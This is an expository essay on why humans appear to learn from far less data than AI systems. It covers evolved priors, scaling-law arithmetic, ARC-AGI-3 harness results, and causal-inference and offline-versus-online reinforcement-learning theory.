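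Each run of evolution trained about 4,000 bodies, using a total of 20 billion interactions. An evolved body that halves training time can save a later learner at most 2.5 million of its 5 million interactions, so at least 8,000 learners would have to use that body to save as many interactions as evolution used.

### Discovering a learning rule

A better learning rule could help with a wider range of tasks than a better body or set of weights. Most RL systems use rules that people designed. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues (2025) had a computer find a rule from the experience of a population of agents playing many different games.

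In their system, one neural network is the learning rule for all the agents. It takes in an agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and produces targets that the agent adjusts its policy and predictions towards. The outer loop changes this network so that agents trained with it earn more reward. The resulting rule outperformed all existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari video games, and did well on other tests that were not used to discover it.

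The search for the best rule took about 600 million steps in each of the 57 games, or 34 billion in all. That is only about three times as much experience per game as a single agent of the usual kind gets. Evolution relies on random mutation and selection, which gain very little information from each life, whereas this search could use gradients. The agents still learned by trial and error, but finding a head start of this kind doesn't require evolution's method.

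### A head start without trial and error

Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models a head start without using text or having the models learn by trial and error. They used neural cellular automata, grids of cells that change in steps. The same small neural network determines every cell's next state from the current states of that cell and its neighbours. Changing the network produces a different pattern, so researchers can generate as much varied data as they want.

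The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on about 160 million tokens of this synthetic data before training them on text. The models then converged 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than they would have without the synthetic data, so they needed roughly 63% to 71% as much training on text to reach the same level. On a corpus of 10 billion tokens, that speed-up would save about 3 to 4 billion tokens of training, many times the number of synthetic tokens.

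The grids contain no words or facts about the world, so the benefit must come from something more general. One plausible explanation is that a model learns to infer a hidden rule from earlier parts of a sequence and use it to predict what comes next, which also helps with text. If so, a fixed set of computer-generated data can supply some of the general-purpose structure that a brain gets from evolution. The speed-up is far smaller than the elevenfold one Midler and Vazquez found, but they evolved and tested their networks on the same task, while grids and text have little in common.

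People designed the transformer, the training method and the family of grids, and the models still needed text to learn language. The experiment shows that a head start can come from something other than evolution, but it doesn't show that a computer-generated one could replace everything people inherit.

### From small models to brains

These experiments make it plausible that evolution speeds up learning in animals, and they show that it can do so without passing on anything that parents learned. We can't infer the size of the speed-up in animals from them, because a speed-up is relative to some other starting point, and no animal has a randomly wired brain to serve as the comparison. The elevenfold figure is for one small network and one task, and it might have been considerably different with a different amount of training per generation.

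The simulations also start with much of what evolution had to discover. Midler and Vazquez's networks could use gradient descent from the first generation, and Gupta and colleagues' animals started with a working reinforcement learning algorithm. Biological evolution had to produce neurons, a way of changing their connections, and signals that distinguish success from failure. The resources these outer loops used are therefore a poor guide to the resources needed to evolve a brain from nothing.

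The environments were also much simpler and more stable than natural ones. Turney points out that no single bias suits every environment. A brain that evolved among solid objects and other animals might therefore learn quickly about both but have no advantage in algebra. Many tasks used to compare people with machines, such as video games, are full of objects, ladders and enemies that people already know how to interpret.

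## Do people learn from less data than machines, and is evolution the reason?

People become fluent in a language, and competent at much else, after hearing and reading about 200 million words by adulthood (assuming roughly 2,000 words an hour). In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train leading language models. He calls the difference close to a million-fold and argues that none of the usual explanations, including evolution, can account for it.

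The ratio is probably smaller than a million. Developers of several recent open models have reported training on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 200,000 times a person's 200 million words. A ratio of a million would require 200 trillion tokens.

Even 50,000 needs explaining. Some of Patel's critics think most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, because people start with evolved priors and years of childhood experience, take in far more than words, and have brains larger than any language model. They think known methods could close most of the remaining gap with more computation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how the brain learns, agrees that the comparison is hard to make precise. But he thinks the brain still learns from much less data than today's neural networks, and that its learning algorithm is very different from theirs.

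### Words, senses and imagination

The size of the gap, and even its direction, depends on what counts as experience:

| What counts | Person | Language model | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or tokens | 200 million by adulthood | 30 trillion | Model, by 150,000 times |
| All the senses, in Patel's rough token equivalent | 100 billion by adulthood | 30 trillion | Model, by 300 times |
| Information from the eyes, in bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ by age 12 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | Person, by 15 times |

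The last row uses Koch and colleagues' (2006) estimate that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, which they based on recordings from guinea pigs. The model's figure assumes a corpus of 40 trillion tokens with about 4 bits each.

Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, yet people who are blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't directly require sight. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* similarly notes that fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, is often normal in deaf and blind people. A huge quantity of visual data therefore can't be what makes human intelligence general.

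Senses other than sight may still matter a lot. A blind child can learn that a table is solid by touching it, which takes far fewer bits than seeing it from every angle, and can also move things and find out what happens. Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. But signing is language too, so a deaf child in a signing family may get as much language as a hearing child does from speech.

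Practice in the imagination is also hard to count. Some game-playing systems, such as EfficientZero and Dreamer, need little real experience because they practise inside a learned world model, and critics suggest that the brain does something similar. Byrnes replies that imagined practice still counts as practice. The chess program AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, and he would consider that number important even if all but 100 of the games could have happened "in its head". He adds that a person replaying a memory or imagining a chess game is usually not paying attention to anything else, so imagination replaces some sensory experience and may not add much to the total amount of experience.

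All these comparisons also leave out how well each learner performs. A leading language model knows more law, medicine and programming than any one person, and even the models of 2022 were better than people at predicting the next token. But people learn many practical skills that the models lack. The ratio between the two amounts of data doesn't show how much data either learner would need to match the other.

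### Knowledge that people bring to a game

Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much human priors matter by removing familiar cues from a simple platform game. In one version they replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, so players could no longer recognise a key or a monster. In others they made ladders look like the background, gave similar objects different appearances, or rotated the game so gravity pulled sideways.

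People normally finished the game in under two minutes. When the researchers hid all the main visual cues about objects at once, people took more than 20 minutes, explored almost at random, and often resorted to memorising which moves had worked. The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity reward on a smaller, related game. Most of the visual changes made little difference to the agent because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders, but it learned more slowly when similar things no longer looked alike.

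Much of people's apparent speed at learning a new game comes from what they already know. Even the hardest version left some of that knowledge in place, since people could still see shapes, navigate, and expect objects to persist and their actions to have effects.

The experiment can't show how much of this knowledge comes from evolution. The players were adults who had climbed ladders and used keys, and many had probably played similar games. The expectation that objects persist could be largely innate, but people learn that a key opens a door from culture and experience.

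Patel objects to the evolutionary explanation, arguing that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained model's weights. Five trillion weights at 16 bits each would take up about 13,000 times the genome's capacity.

This objection doesn't rule out an evolved advantage in how we learn. Patel himself suggests that evolution found good settings for learning and good "loss functions", the internal signals a learner uses to work out what to improve. The code that defines a language model's architecture and training method can fit in well under a megabyte, so the genome has room for much more built-in structure than engineers have given their models. We can't infer from the genome's size how much data such structure saves.

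### Matching the data

A better test is to give an animal and a machine the same experience. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) did this with newborn chicks, which researchers can raise from hatching in a fully controlled environment. Each chick lived in a chamber where the only object it could see was a virtual one on a screen. The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what an agent would see as it moved around, and used these images to train vision transformers, a common type of image-processing network. The networks had no labels during this training and learned by treating images close together in time as related.

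Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. At least for this task, the result contradicts the common belief that vision transformers need far more data than a newborn brain. It also suggests that this ability doesn't require a specifically evolved prior, because the networks had none.

The match was not perfect. A chick shows that it recognises an object by staying near it, but the researchers had to train a simple classifier to read the answer from each network. Recognising one object is also a small part of what a chick can do. It walks, pecks and keeps warm with very little practice.

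In the BabyLM Challenge, teams train language models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of 13. Warstadt and colleagues (2023) reported that the winning entries in the first round did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests cover grammar, understanding of sentences, and how models generalise. Most attempts to imitate childhood by training on easier text first brought little or no improvement.

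In the next round, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that entries that used more training computation tended to perform better. None of the entries that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. Like the evidence from blind people, this result gives little support to the simple explanation that children learn language quickly because they see so much, although still images are a poor substitute for a child's surroundings.

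These results suggest that models can learn much of grammar from far fewer than 30 trillion tokens. But the teams could train on the same text repeatedly, and no BabyLM entry comes close to the general competence of a 13-year-old. Most of the trillions of tokens in an ordinary training corpus probably teach facts and skills that these tests don't measure.

### Would a larger model need less data?

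The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts the largest language models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is only a guess, the brain is about 20 times larger. Larger models generally need less data to reach the same performance, so the brain's size might explain why people need so few words.

The Chinchilla scaling law gives a way to estimate the saving. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) derived it by training more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

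L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, the second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite data.

The computation used for training is roughly proportional to N × D. The best way to divide a fixed amount of it is to increase N until a further 1% increase would reduce the loss by exactly as much as a 1% increase in D. This happens when

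αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this "compute-optimal" point, the size term is β/α times the data term, so together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term. It can therefore afford a larger data term, and reaches the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, where

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Rearranging this gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The original estimates of α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849 give a factor of 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants fit the data poorly because Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. Patel rounds the saving to about 10. For a model only 20 times larger, like the brain in the comparison above, the saving would be about fourfold.

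If a compute-optimal model needs 30 trillion tokens, an infinitely large one would still need about 4 trillion, which is 20,000 times as many as a person hears and reads. So if the scaling law holds, model size alone can't explain the gap between how much data people and models need.

The calculation assumes that the original model was compute-optimal. Many smaller models are far from it, because developers train them on extra data to make them cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, mention models with 2,000 training tokens per parameter, when the compute-optimal number under the law is about 20. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model could match one of these with about 160 times less data. But most of that saving comes from undoing the choice to train on extra data. If the small model had used 30 trillion tokens, the gap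 with people would still be nearly a thousand-fold.

More seriously, the law may have the wrong form. It treats the effects of model size and data as independent, but Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that they interact. The standard law's errors were largest when a model was very large or very small for its data. The researchers fitted both the standard law and one with an interaction to two large sets of training runs. The saving depends on α and β in the same way in both versions, and the fitted values give factors from about 2.6 to 14, far below 50,000.

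A brain-like learner would also be far outside the range of the experiments. With 200 million words and 100 trillion synapses, a person has about two millionths of a word per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the law fitted them badly. Some of these large models had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computation. With ordinary training methods, a model that is very large for its data may therefore do worse than the law predicts.

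Kim and colleagues tested what happens when data are scarce but computation is plentiful. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a person. With standard methods, making the model larger eventually made it worse, because it fitted the training text too closely. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. They fixed this by increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to as much as 30 times its usual strength.

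With that change, they estimated that an infinitely large model would perform as well as the best standard model trained on 2.29 times as much data. Averaging the predictions of many such models raised the estimate to 5.17 times. Both are extrapolations, but they did train five models of 1.4 billion parameters, which together reached 3.75 times. So even with unlimited computation, these methods would make 200 million tokens only about as useful as a billion.

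The Chinchilla law and Kim and colleagues' results describe transformers that learn by predicting text. As Patel argues, they make it unlikely that scaling up the same method would let a model learn from as little data as a person does. They don't show what a different learning algorithm could do, and a better algorithm is one of the things evolution might have produced.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

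Another way to compare learners is to let each keep everything it already knows, rather than start from nothing, and see how quickly it learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of simple video games for testing this. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has a few actions, but gets no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the game's rules in harder ways.

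The designers tried to limit the advantage of prior knowledge. The games have no words, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys, and rely only on basic ideas like solid objects, symmetry, gravity and other agents. To limit success by guessing, the designers rejected games in which random play could beat any level after the first within a million steps. People who had never seen the games could solve all of them, usually in a few minutes each.

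The score depends on the number of actions. If first-time human players set a baseline of h actions for a level and the model takes a actions, it scores

(h/a)²

up to a maximum of 115% for the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, as *Schema* (2026) explains, and a model gets nothing for levels it doesn't finish. Only actions in the game count, so a model can do any amount of reasoning between moves.

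In March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Scores have risen quickly since then, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored about three times its previous score when it could keep its reasoning and summarise older material.

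The difference was also large for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September:

| Harness | What the model keeps between actions | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its internal reasoning | 99.9% |
| Provider Adapter, with reasoning effort set to "none" | As above | 96.7% |

The first figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the other two from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline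 on 96% of levels.

Other companies' models have caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores dated November 2026 of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores can be compared with Astra's 62.7% only if all the models were tested with the same harness.

In these games, the best models need about as many actions as a first-time human player, so AI systems no longer always need far more experience than people to learn something new. These models have no evolutionary history of their own, but their training on human text gives them indirect access to much of what people know.

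Their training may also have included a lot of practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, because Google's Gemini 3 correctly used their code for colours without being told it. The official ARC-AGI-3 tests use games that the public can't see, but a developer could still generate many games in the same style. A model trained on those games would be like an experienced gamer, and the number of actions it took in a new game would leave out most of the practice it had needed.

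### The cost of one more skill

Patel argues that a pretrained model needs more data than a person to learn a further skill. If evolution were the whole explanation for why people need so little, and pretraining did the same job as evolution, the model should need about as little as a person does. He writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes for each new skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may also make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

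Within a conversation, however, a language model can often pick up an invented notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the instructions once. ARC-AGI-3 also tests this kind of learning. But what the model learns this way usually lasts only while the material stays in its context, whereas a person who learns a notation may remember it for years. Patel's objection is strongest for skills that require lasting changes to a model's weights.

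His evidence for that objection is indirect. Job advertisements and spending on data show how much of it companies use, but not the minimum they need. As Patel acknowledges, a company can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, so it can afford to be extremely wasteful. It also has good reason to pay for thousands of extra examples if they make a product slightly more reliable.

Kim and colleagues measured how much of this data is unnecessary in one case by further training a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. The table shows its average score on three maths tests.

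| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| 4 billion tokens, standard method | 31% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes | 36% |
| 4 billion tokens, average of eight such models | 41% |
| 73 billion tokens, standard method | 39% |

Better methods therefore got slightly better results with 4 billion tokens than the standard method got with 73 billion. Companies could probably teach many skills with much less data than they use now. But 4 billion tokens is still 20 times as many words as a person takes in by adulthood, and the improved models got only 53% on a test of primary-school word problems. A larger model would probably have needed less data.

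Driving is the most common example of a skill that people learn quickly. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that even after adding 16 years of earlier experience, the teenager has used at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than self-driving cars. Waymo's cars have covered about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion while supervising its software. At an average of 30 miles per hour, Waymo's miles would take about 70 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake, and Tesla's about 3,600 times as long. Patel's range fits Tesla but not Waymo, unless we also count the billions of miles that Waymo has simulated. We also don't know how many of these miles either company needed for training.

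Cars also have to use small models. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or roughly one parameter for every 3,000 synapses in a human brain. A model that small may need much more data than a larger one.

Byrnes thinks these explanations are incomplete because the brain can do things that no existing algorithm can, even with the same data. If a known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, he thinks someone would already have used it to make a self-driving car, since that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

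In reply, one of his critics gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving, but says the resulting model would be too large for a car's computer. If the driving is continuous, two years is about 17,500 hours. That is less than the 90,000-plus hours the teenager has been awake since birth, but nearly 900 times the teenager's experience since the first driving lesson.

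## What can a learner find out by acting that a fixed record cannot tell it?

Comparing data by hours, words or bits leaves out who chose the actions in it, and why. A learner that chooses its own actions can sometimes use a few hundred attempts to answer a question that no amount of recorded data would settle. In other cases, one recorded success helps the learner more than a million attempts of its own.

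### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital treats 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones. A drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. The doctors give it to 90 of the severe patients but only 10 of the mild ones, and nobody records how ill each patient was.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients who recover | 45 of 90 | 3 of 10 |
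| Mild patients who recover | 9 of 10 | 72 of 90 |
| All patients, as the record shows them | 54% | 75% |
| Expected result of a randomised trial | 70% | 55% |

A drug that helps patients can look harmful in a fixed record if most of the people who took it were very ill. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so the treated and untreated groups contain about the same mix of severe and mild cases, and comparing them shows the drug's benefit.

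A longer record would not help, because a million more patients treated in the same way would only make the 54% and 75% figures more precise. The record would look identical if all the patients were equally ill and the drug really did lower recovery from 75% to 54%. But a trial with about 320 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's real benefit, by the usual statistical formula.

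It's also hard to know how best to use the record. A learner that picks the option with the better recorded outcome would give the drug to nobody, and 55% of patients would recover. One that copies the doctors but can't see severity would give it to a random half, and 62.5% would recover. Under the doctors' own choices, 64.5% recover. A learner that tries both options at random on some patients and then keeps the better one would end up giving the drug to everyone, and 70% would recover.

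### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question. Association questions concern what can be inferred from one observation about another, such as how often patients who took a drug recovered. Intervention questions concern what would happen if someone gave a patient the drug. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment, given what did happen.

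Pearl's notation distinguishes the first two. P(recovery | drug) is the recovery rate among people who happened to take the drug, which is 54% in the example. P(recovery | do(drug)) is the recovery rate if everyone were made to take it, which is 70%.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that the answers at one of these layers almost never settle all the questions at a higher one. They describe the world as a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and some outside influences. An intervention replaces one of the equations with a fixed value and leaves the rest alone. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that if such a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that a lower layer's answers determine all of a higher layer's is zero. Between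 association and intervention there are no exceptions, because for every model there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose half of a population would survive an illness with or without treatment, and the other half would die either way. In a second population, half would survive only with the treatment and half only without it. Any trial in either population would find that 50% survive in both arms. But a patient who takes the treatment and dies would have died anyway in the first population, and would have survived without the treatment in the second. No experiment can distinguish the two populations, because nobody can treat the same patient again from the same starting point. A simulator that can return to a saved moment, like the one for the door-opening humanoid, can show what would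 have happened under a different action, but only in the simulated world.

### How much is missing

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that something is missing from a record but not how much. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measured the missing information in bits. One of his constructions can be pictured as a master switch and two rows of ten lamps. Each lamp in the second row may depend on any of the lamps in the first, which leaves 100 yes-or-no questions about the wiring. Normally the lamps are all on or all off, so someone who only watches learns nothing about the wiring, however long they watch, and has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of guessing it all correctly.

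Someone who can force a lamp off learns the wiring quickly. If they force off one lamp in the first row while the master switch is on, the lamps in the second row that depend on it go out and the others stay lit. Doing this once for each of the ten lamps in the first row is enough, and in the worst case all ten tests are necessary. The master switch is on only half the time, so each test takes about two attempts on average, or about 20 attempts in all. With n variables, the information missing from a fixed record can grow in proportion to n².

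Emadi designed this system to make watching as unhelpful as possible, and most real systems are less extreme. If each lamp instead has its own independent faults, so that every combination of on and off sometimes occurs, and no two influences cancel out, then the missing information grows at most in proportion to n log n. Random faults can partly substitute for experiments, since a lamp that fails by itself shows which others depend on it. If the observer also has the wiring diagram, the missing information shrinks to a constant.

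### When a record is enough

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out learning about causes from records. It means that the learner needs some further assumption or knowledge. In the hospital, recording severity would be enough. The learner could work out the recovery rate within each group and then weight the groups by their size:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = ½ × 50% + ½ × 90% = 70%.

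This adjustment is valid if its variables meet the back-door criterion. They must not be effects of the drug, and they must account for every link between treatment and recovery other than the drug's own effect. The record alone can't confirm that they do, because it might lack a relevant variable that nobody thought to measure.

Chance events can also substitute for an experiment. In Shao's airline example, where holidays raise both prices and sales, the price of fuel affects fares without affecting how many people want to fly. If sales fall after fuel costs rise, the higher fares are the likely reason. Statisticians call fuel price an instrumental variable here. Shao notes that such methods need strong assumptions that real data may not satisfy. For example, a rise in fuel prices might coincide with a recession, which could also reduce sales.

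A learner can find out what an intervention does without carrying it out itself, as long as nothing hidden influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. A stored randomised trial, for example, is offline data, and it gives the right answer about a drug's effect. A learner that chooses its actions at random, or based only on information it has recorded, can be sure that its own actions meet this condition, but it usually can't be sure that other people's do.

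### Coverage

Most theory about offline RL assumes that each recorded action depends only on the recorded state. Even when this is true, a record can fail because it contains too few examples of the situations that matter.

The usual measure of this is the concentrability coefficient,

C = max [d(s, a) / μ(s, a)].

Here μ(s, a) is the share of the record in which someone took action a in state s, and d(s, a) is the share of the time that a given policy would be in state s and take action a. The maximum is over the states, actions and policies under consideration. In the hospital, with severity now recorded, mild patients who took the drug make up 10 of the 200 cases, or 5%. Under a policy of treating everyone they would make up 50%, so the ratio is 10. No other policy gives a higher ratio, so C is 10. In a randomised trial each of the four combinations makes up 25% of the data, and C is 2.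 The learner would need five times as many hospital records as trial records to see the same number of treated mild patients. If the doctors never gave the drug to mild patients, C would be infinite.

A hospital decision has one step, but a robot or a game-playing program takes hundreds and can't see every state even once, so it has to generalise. It usually does this with a value function, which predicts an action's total future reward. Two results show how badly this generalisation can fail when the learner has only a fixed record.

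Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, gave the learner conditions that look very favourable. It describes each state and action with d numbers, called features, and the true value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of them. The recorded data also vary as evenly as possible across all d features. If the task has one step, ordinary linear regression then works well. With H steps, they proved, any method may need on the order of

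(d/2)^H

samples just to estimate how good a given policy is. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is about 10 billion. The environment itself needn't be large, since the hard cases have only about d × H states and two actions.

A learner with a fixed record typically estimates the value of the last step first, then uses that estimate as the target for the step before, and so on back to the start. Errors can multiply at each step. A learner that could run the policy would avoid this by adding up the rewards it received.

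*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that learning from a fixed record can fail even when the record has good coverage. Wang and colleagues' result left this open, because their conditions allow the record to leave out important states. In the 2021 paper's construction, C is at most 16 and the learner has only two candidate value functions to choose between, yet any method needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and the cube root of that is about 10 billion.

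Here the record includes examples from states that no policy could ever reach, and these create false patterns that make two different worlds look alike. A learner acting in the world would never meet those states, so they would not mislead it. In a second version, all the examples come from policies that someone could have run. The number of samples must then grow either with the number of states, or exponentially with C or with how far ahead the learner has to plan.

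Both results describe the worst case, and stronger assumptions remove the barrier. The most common one, called completeness, is that applying one step of look-ahead to any of the learner's candidate value functions gives a function that is also among its candidates. With completeness and a low C, the number of samples a standard method needs doesn't depend on the number of states. Limited interaction can also be enough. Foster and colleagues point out that known methods succeed under nearly the same conditions as their first result if the learner can start from states in the record and try actions from there.

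### What an explorer needs

A learner with no record has to find the important states by itself. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Xie, Foster and colleagues asked when it can do so efficiently. They define coverability as the lowest C that any record could have, including one designed by somebody who knows the environment perfectly. In the hospital example, coverability is 2, which is the value of C for the randomised trial.

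If coverability is low, they proved, a learner can explore efficiently without having such a record or knowing what it would contain. Their proof also assumes completeness. The method keeps every value function that fits the data so far and acts on the most optimistic one. If the optimism is justified, the learner earns a high reward. If not, it gets data that rule the function out. After T attempts, the average shortfall from the best policy is at most roughly proportional to

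H × √(coverability / T),

so four times as many attempts halve it.

Coverability can be low even when the number of states is enormous. A video game has a huge number of possible screens, but they may all be views of a few hundred underlying situations, and only the number of situations matters. This is one reason trial and error can work in environments that look too large to learn.

The result holds only if some record could cover everything that any policy might do. A record that covers only one good policy isn't enough. For example, a safe might have a six-digit code and give no sign of progress until the last digit. Someone with a recording of one successful opening can copy it, but without the recording they may need a million attempts. Somebody could record a good policy for any task, but that doesn't help a learner that doesn't have the recording.

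### Combining the two

Records and exploration have different weaknesses, so each can make up for the other's. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested a simple way of combining them in *Hybrid RL*. Their learner, Hy-Q, starts with a fixed record. In each round it chooses actions using its current value function, adds the new experience to the record, and refits the value function to all the data.

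Suppose the learner wrongly expects a high reward from an action that the record doesn't include. A purely offline learner can't discover the mistake, so offline methods usually have to assume the worst about anything unfamiliar, and doing that rigorously can take an impractical amount of computation. Hy-Q tries the action, gets a lower reward than expected, and corrects its estimate. It can also skip most of the search for rewards because it has the record. Song and colleagues proved that Hy-Q learns efficiently if the record covers at least one good policy, a completeness condition holds, and the environment's complexity is limited.

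Hy-Q was also tested on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which random play almost never earns points. The record had 100,000 steps, and in its most difficult version half came from an expert and half from random play. Hy-Q learned nearly ten times as fast as an online method designed for the game. An offline RL method failed completely with every version of the record. Imitation did reasonably well when at least 80% of the steps came from the expert, but it failed completely with the half-random record because it could not distinguish the expert's steps from the random ones.

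Hy-Q's proven advantage is mainly in computation. Song and colleagues cite an earlier result that a record does not reduce the number of samples needed in problems small enough to list every state in a table. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023), however, finds that in such problems a learner can need fewer samples when it combines a record with exploration than when it uses either alone. The learner relies on the record for the part of the problem it covers and explores only the rest.

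### Why copied errors compound

Imitation also fails on long tasks, such as opening a door, which takes 600 decisions, because a mistake can take the learner into situations that the record doesn't cover. The loss grows with the length of the task.

Suppose a copied policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations that the expert also met. The task has T steps, and each step spent off course costs one point. In the worst case, the first mistake leaves the learner lost until the end. A first mistake at step 1 could therefore cost T points, one at step 2 could cost T − 1, and so on. The chance of making the first mistake at any particular step is at most ε, so the expected loss is at most

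ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is on the order of εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 600, it comes to about 180 points out of 600. Doubling the length of the task raises it to about 720 out of 1,200.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner runs its own policy, and the expert labels each situation it meets with the action the learner should have taken. The learner then trains on these examples along with the old ones. After several rounds, it has examples of how to recover from the mistakes it tends to make. If the learner loses at most u points in recovering from any one mistake, its expected loss is about uεT. With u = 1 and the numbers above, that is 0.6 points rather than 180.

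DAgger doesn't use a reward. The learner's actions determine only which situations the expert labels with the correct action, and that alone can reduce the loss from quadratic to linear in the number of steps, T. Developers of language models use the same idea when they train a model on text it has written. But this only helps if the learner can recover from its mistakes. If one wrong step sends a robot down a flight of stairs, the extra loss from that mistake, u, is close to T, and the total loss is quadratic again.

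### A reply on behalf of copying

The calculation above keeps ε fixed as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the comparison should instead fix the number of complete demonstrations, because a demonstration of a longer task also contains more decisions to learn from.

The argument is short if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the learner chooses among N possible policies, one of which is the expert's, and keeps any that agree with all n demonstrations. Let δ be the probability that a policy disagrees with the expert at some point during a task. It agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−δn). So the chance that any policy with a disagreement rate above δ survives is at most N × e^(−δn). If we accept a 5% chance of being wrong, then

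δ ≤ ln(N/0.05)/n.

With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the chance δ that the copied policy disagrees with the expert at least once during a task is at most 1.7%. The copied policy does exactly what the expert would do until the first disagreement, so its failure rate can be at most 1.7 percentage points higher than the expert's. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the task. For a task with 600 decisions, it corresponds to about one error per 36,000 decisions.

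The loss doesn't grow with the length of the task, T, when the reward depends only on success or failure, but it grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger, when the learner can earn up to one point per step. Foster, Block and Misra also show that having an expert correct the learner can't improve on this in general without extra assumptions, such as mistakes being easy to recover from.

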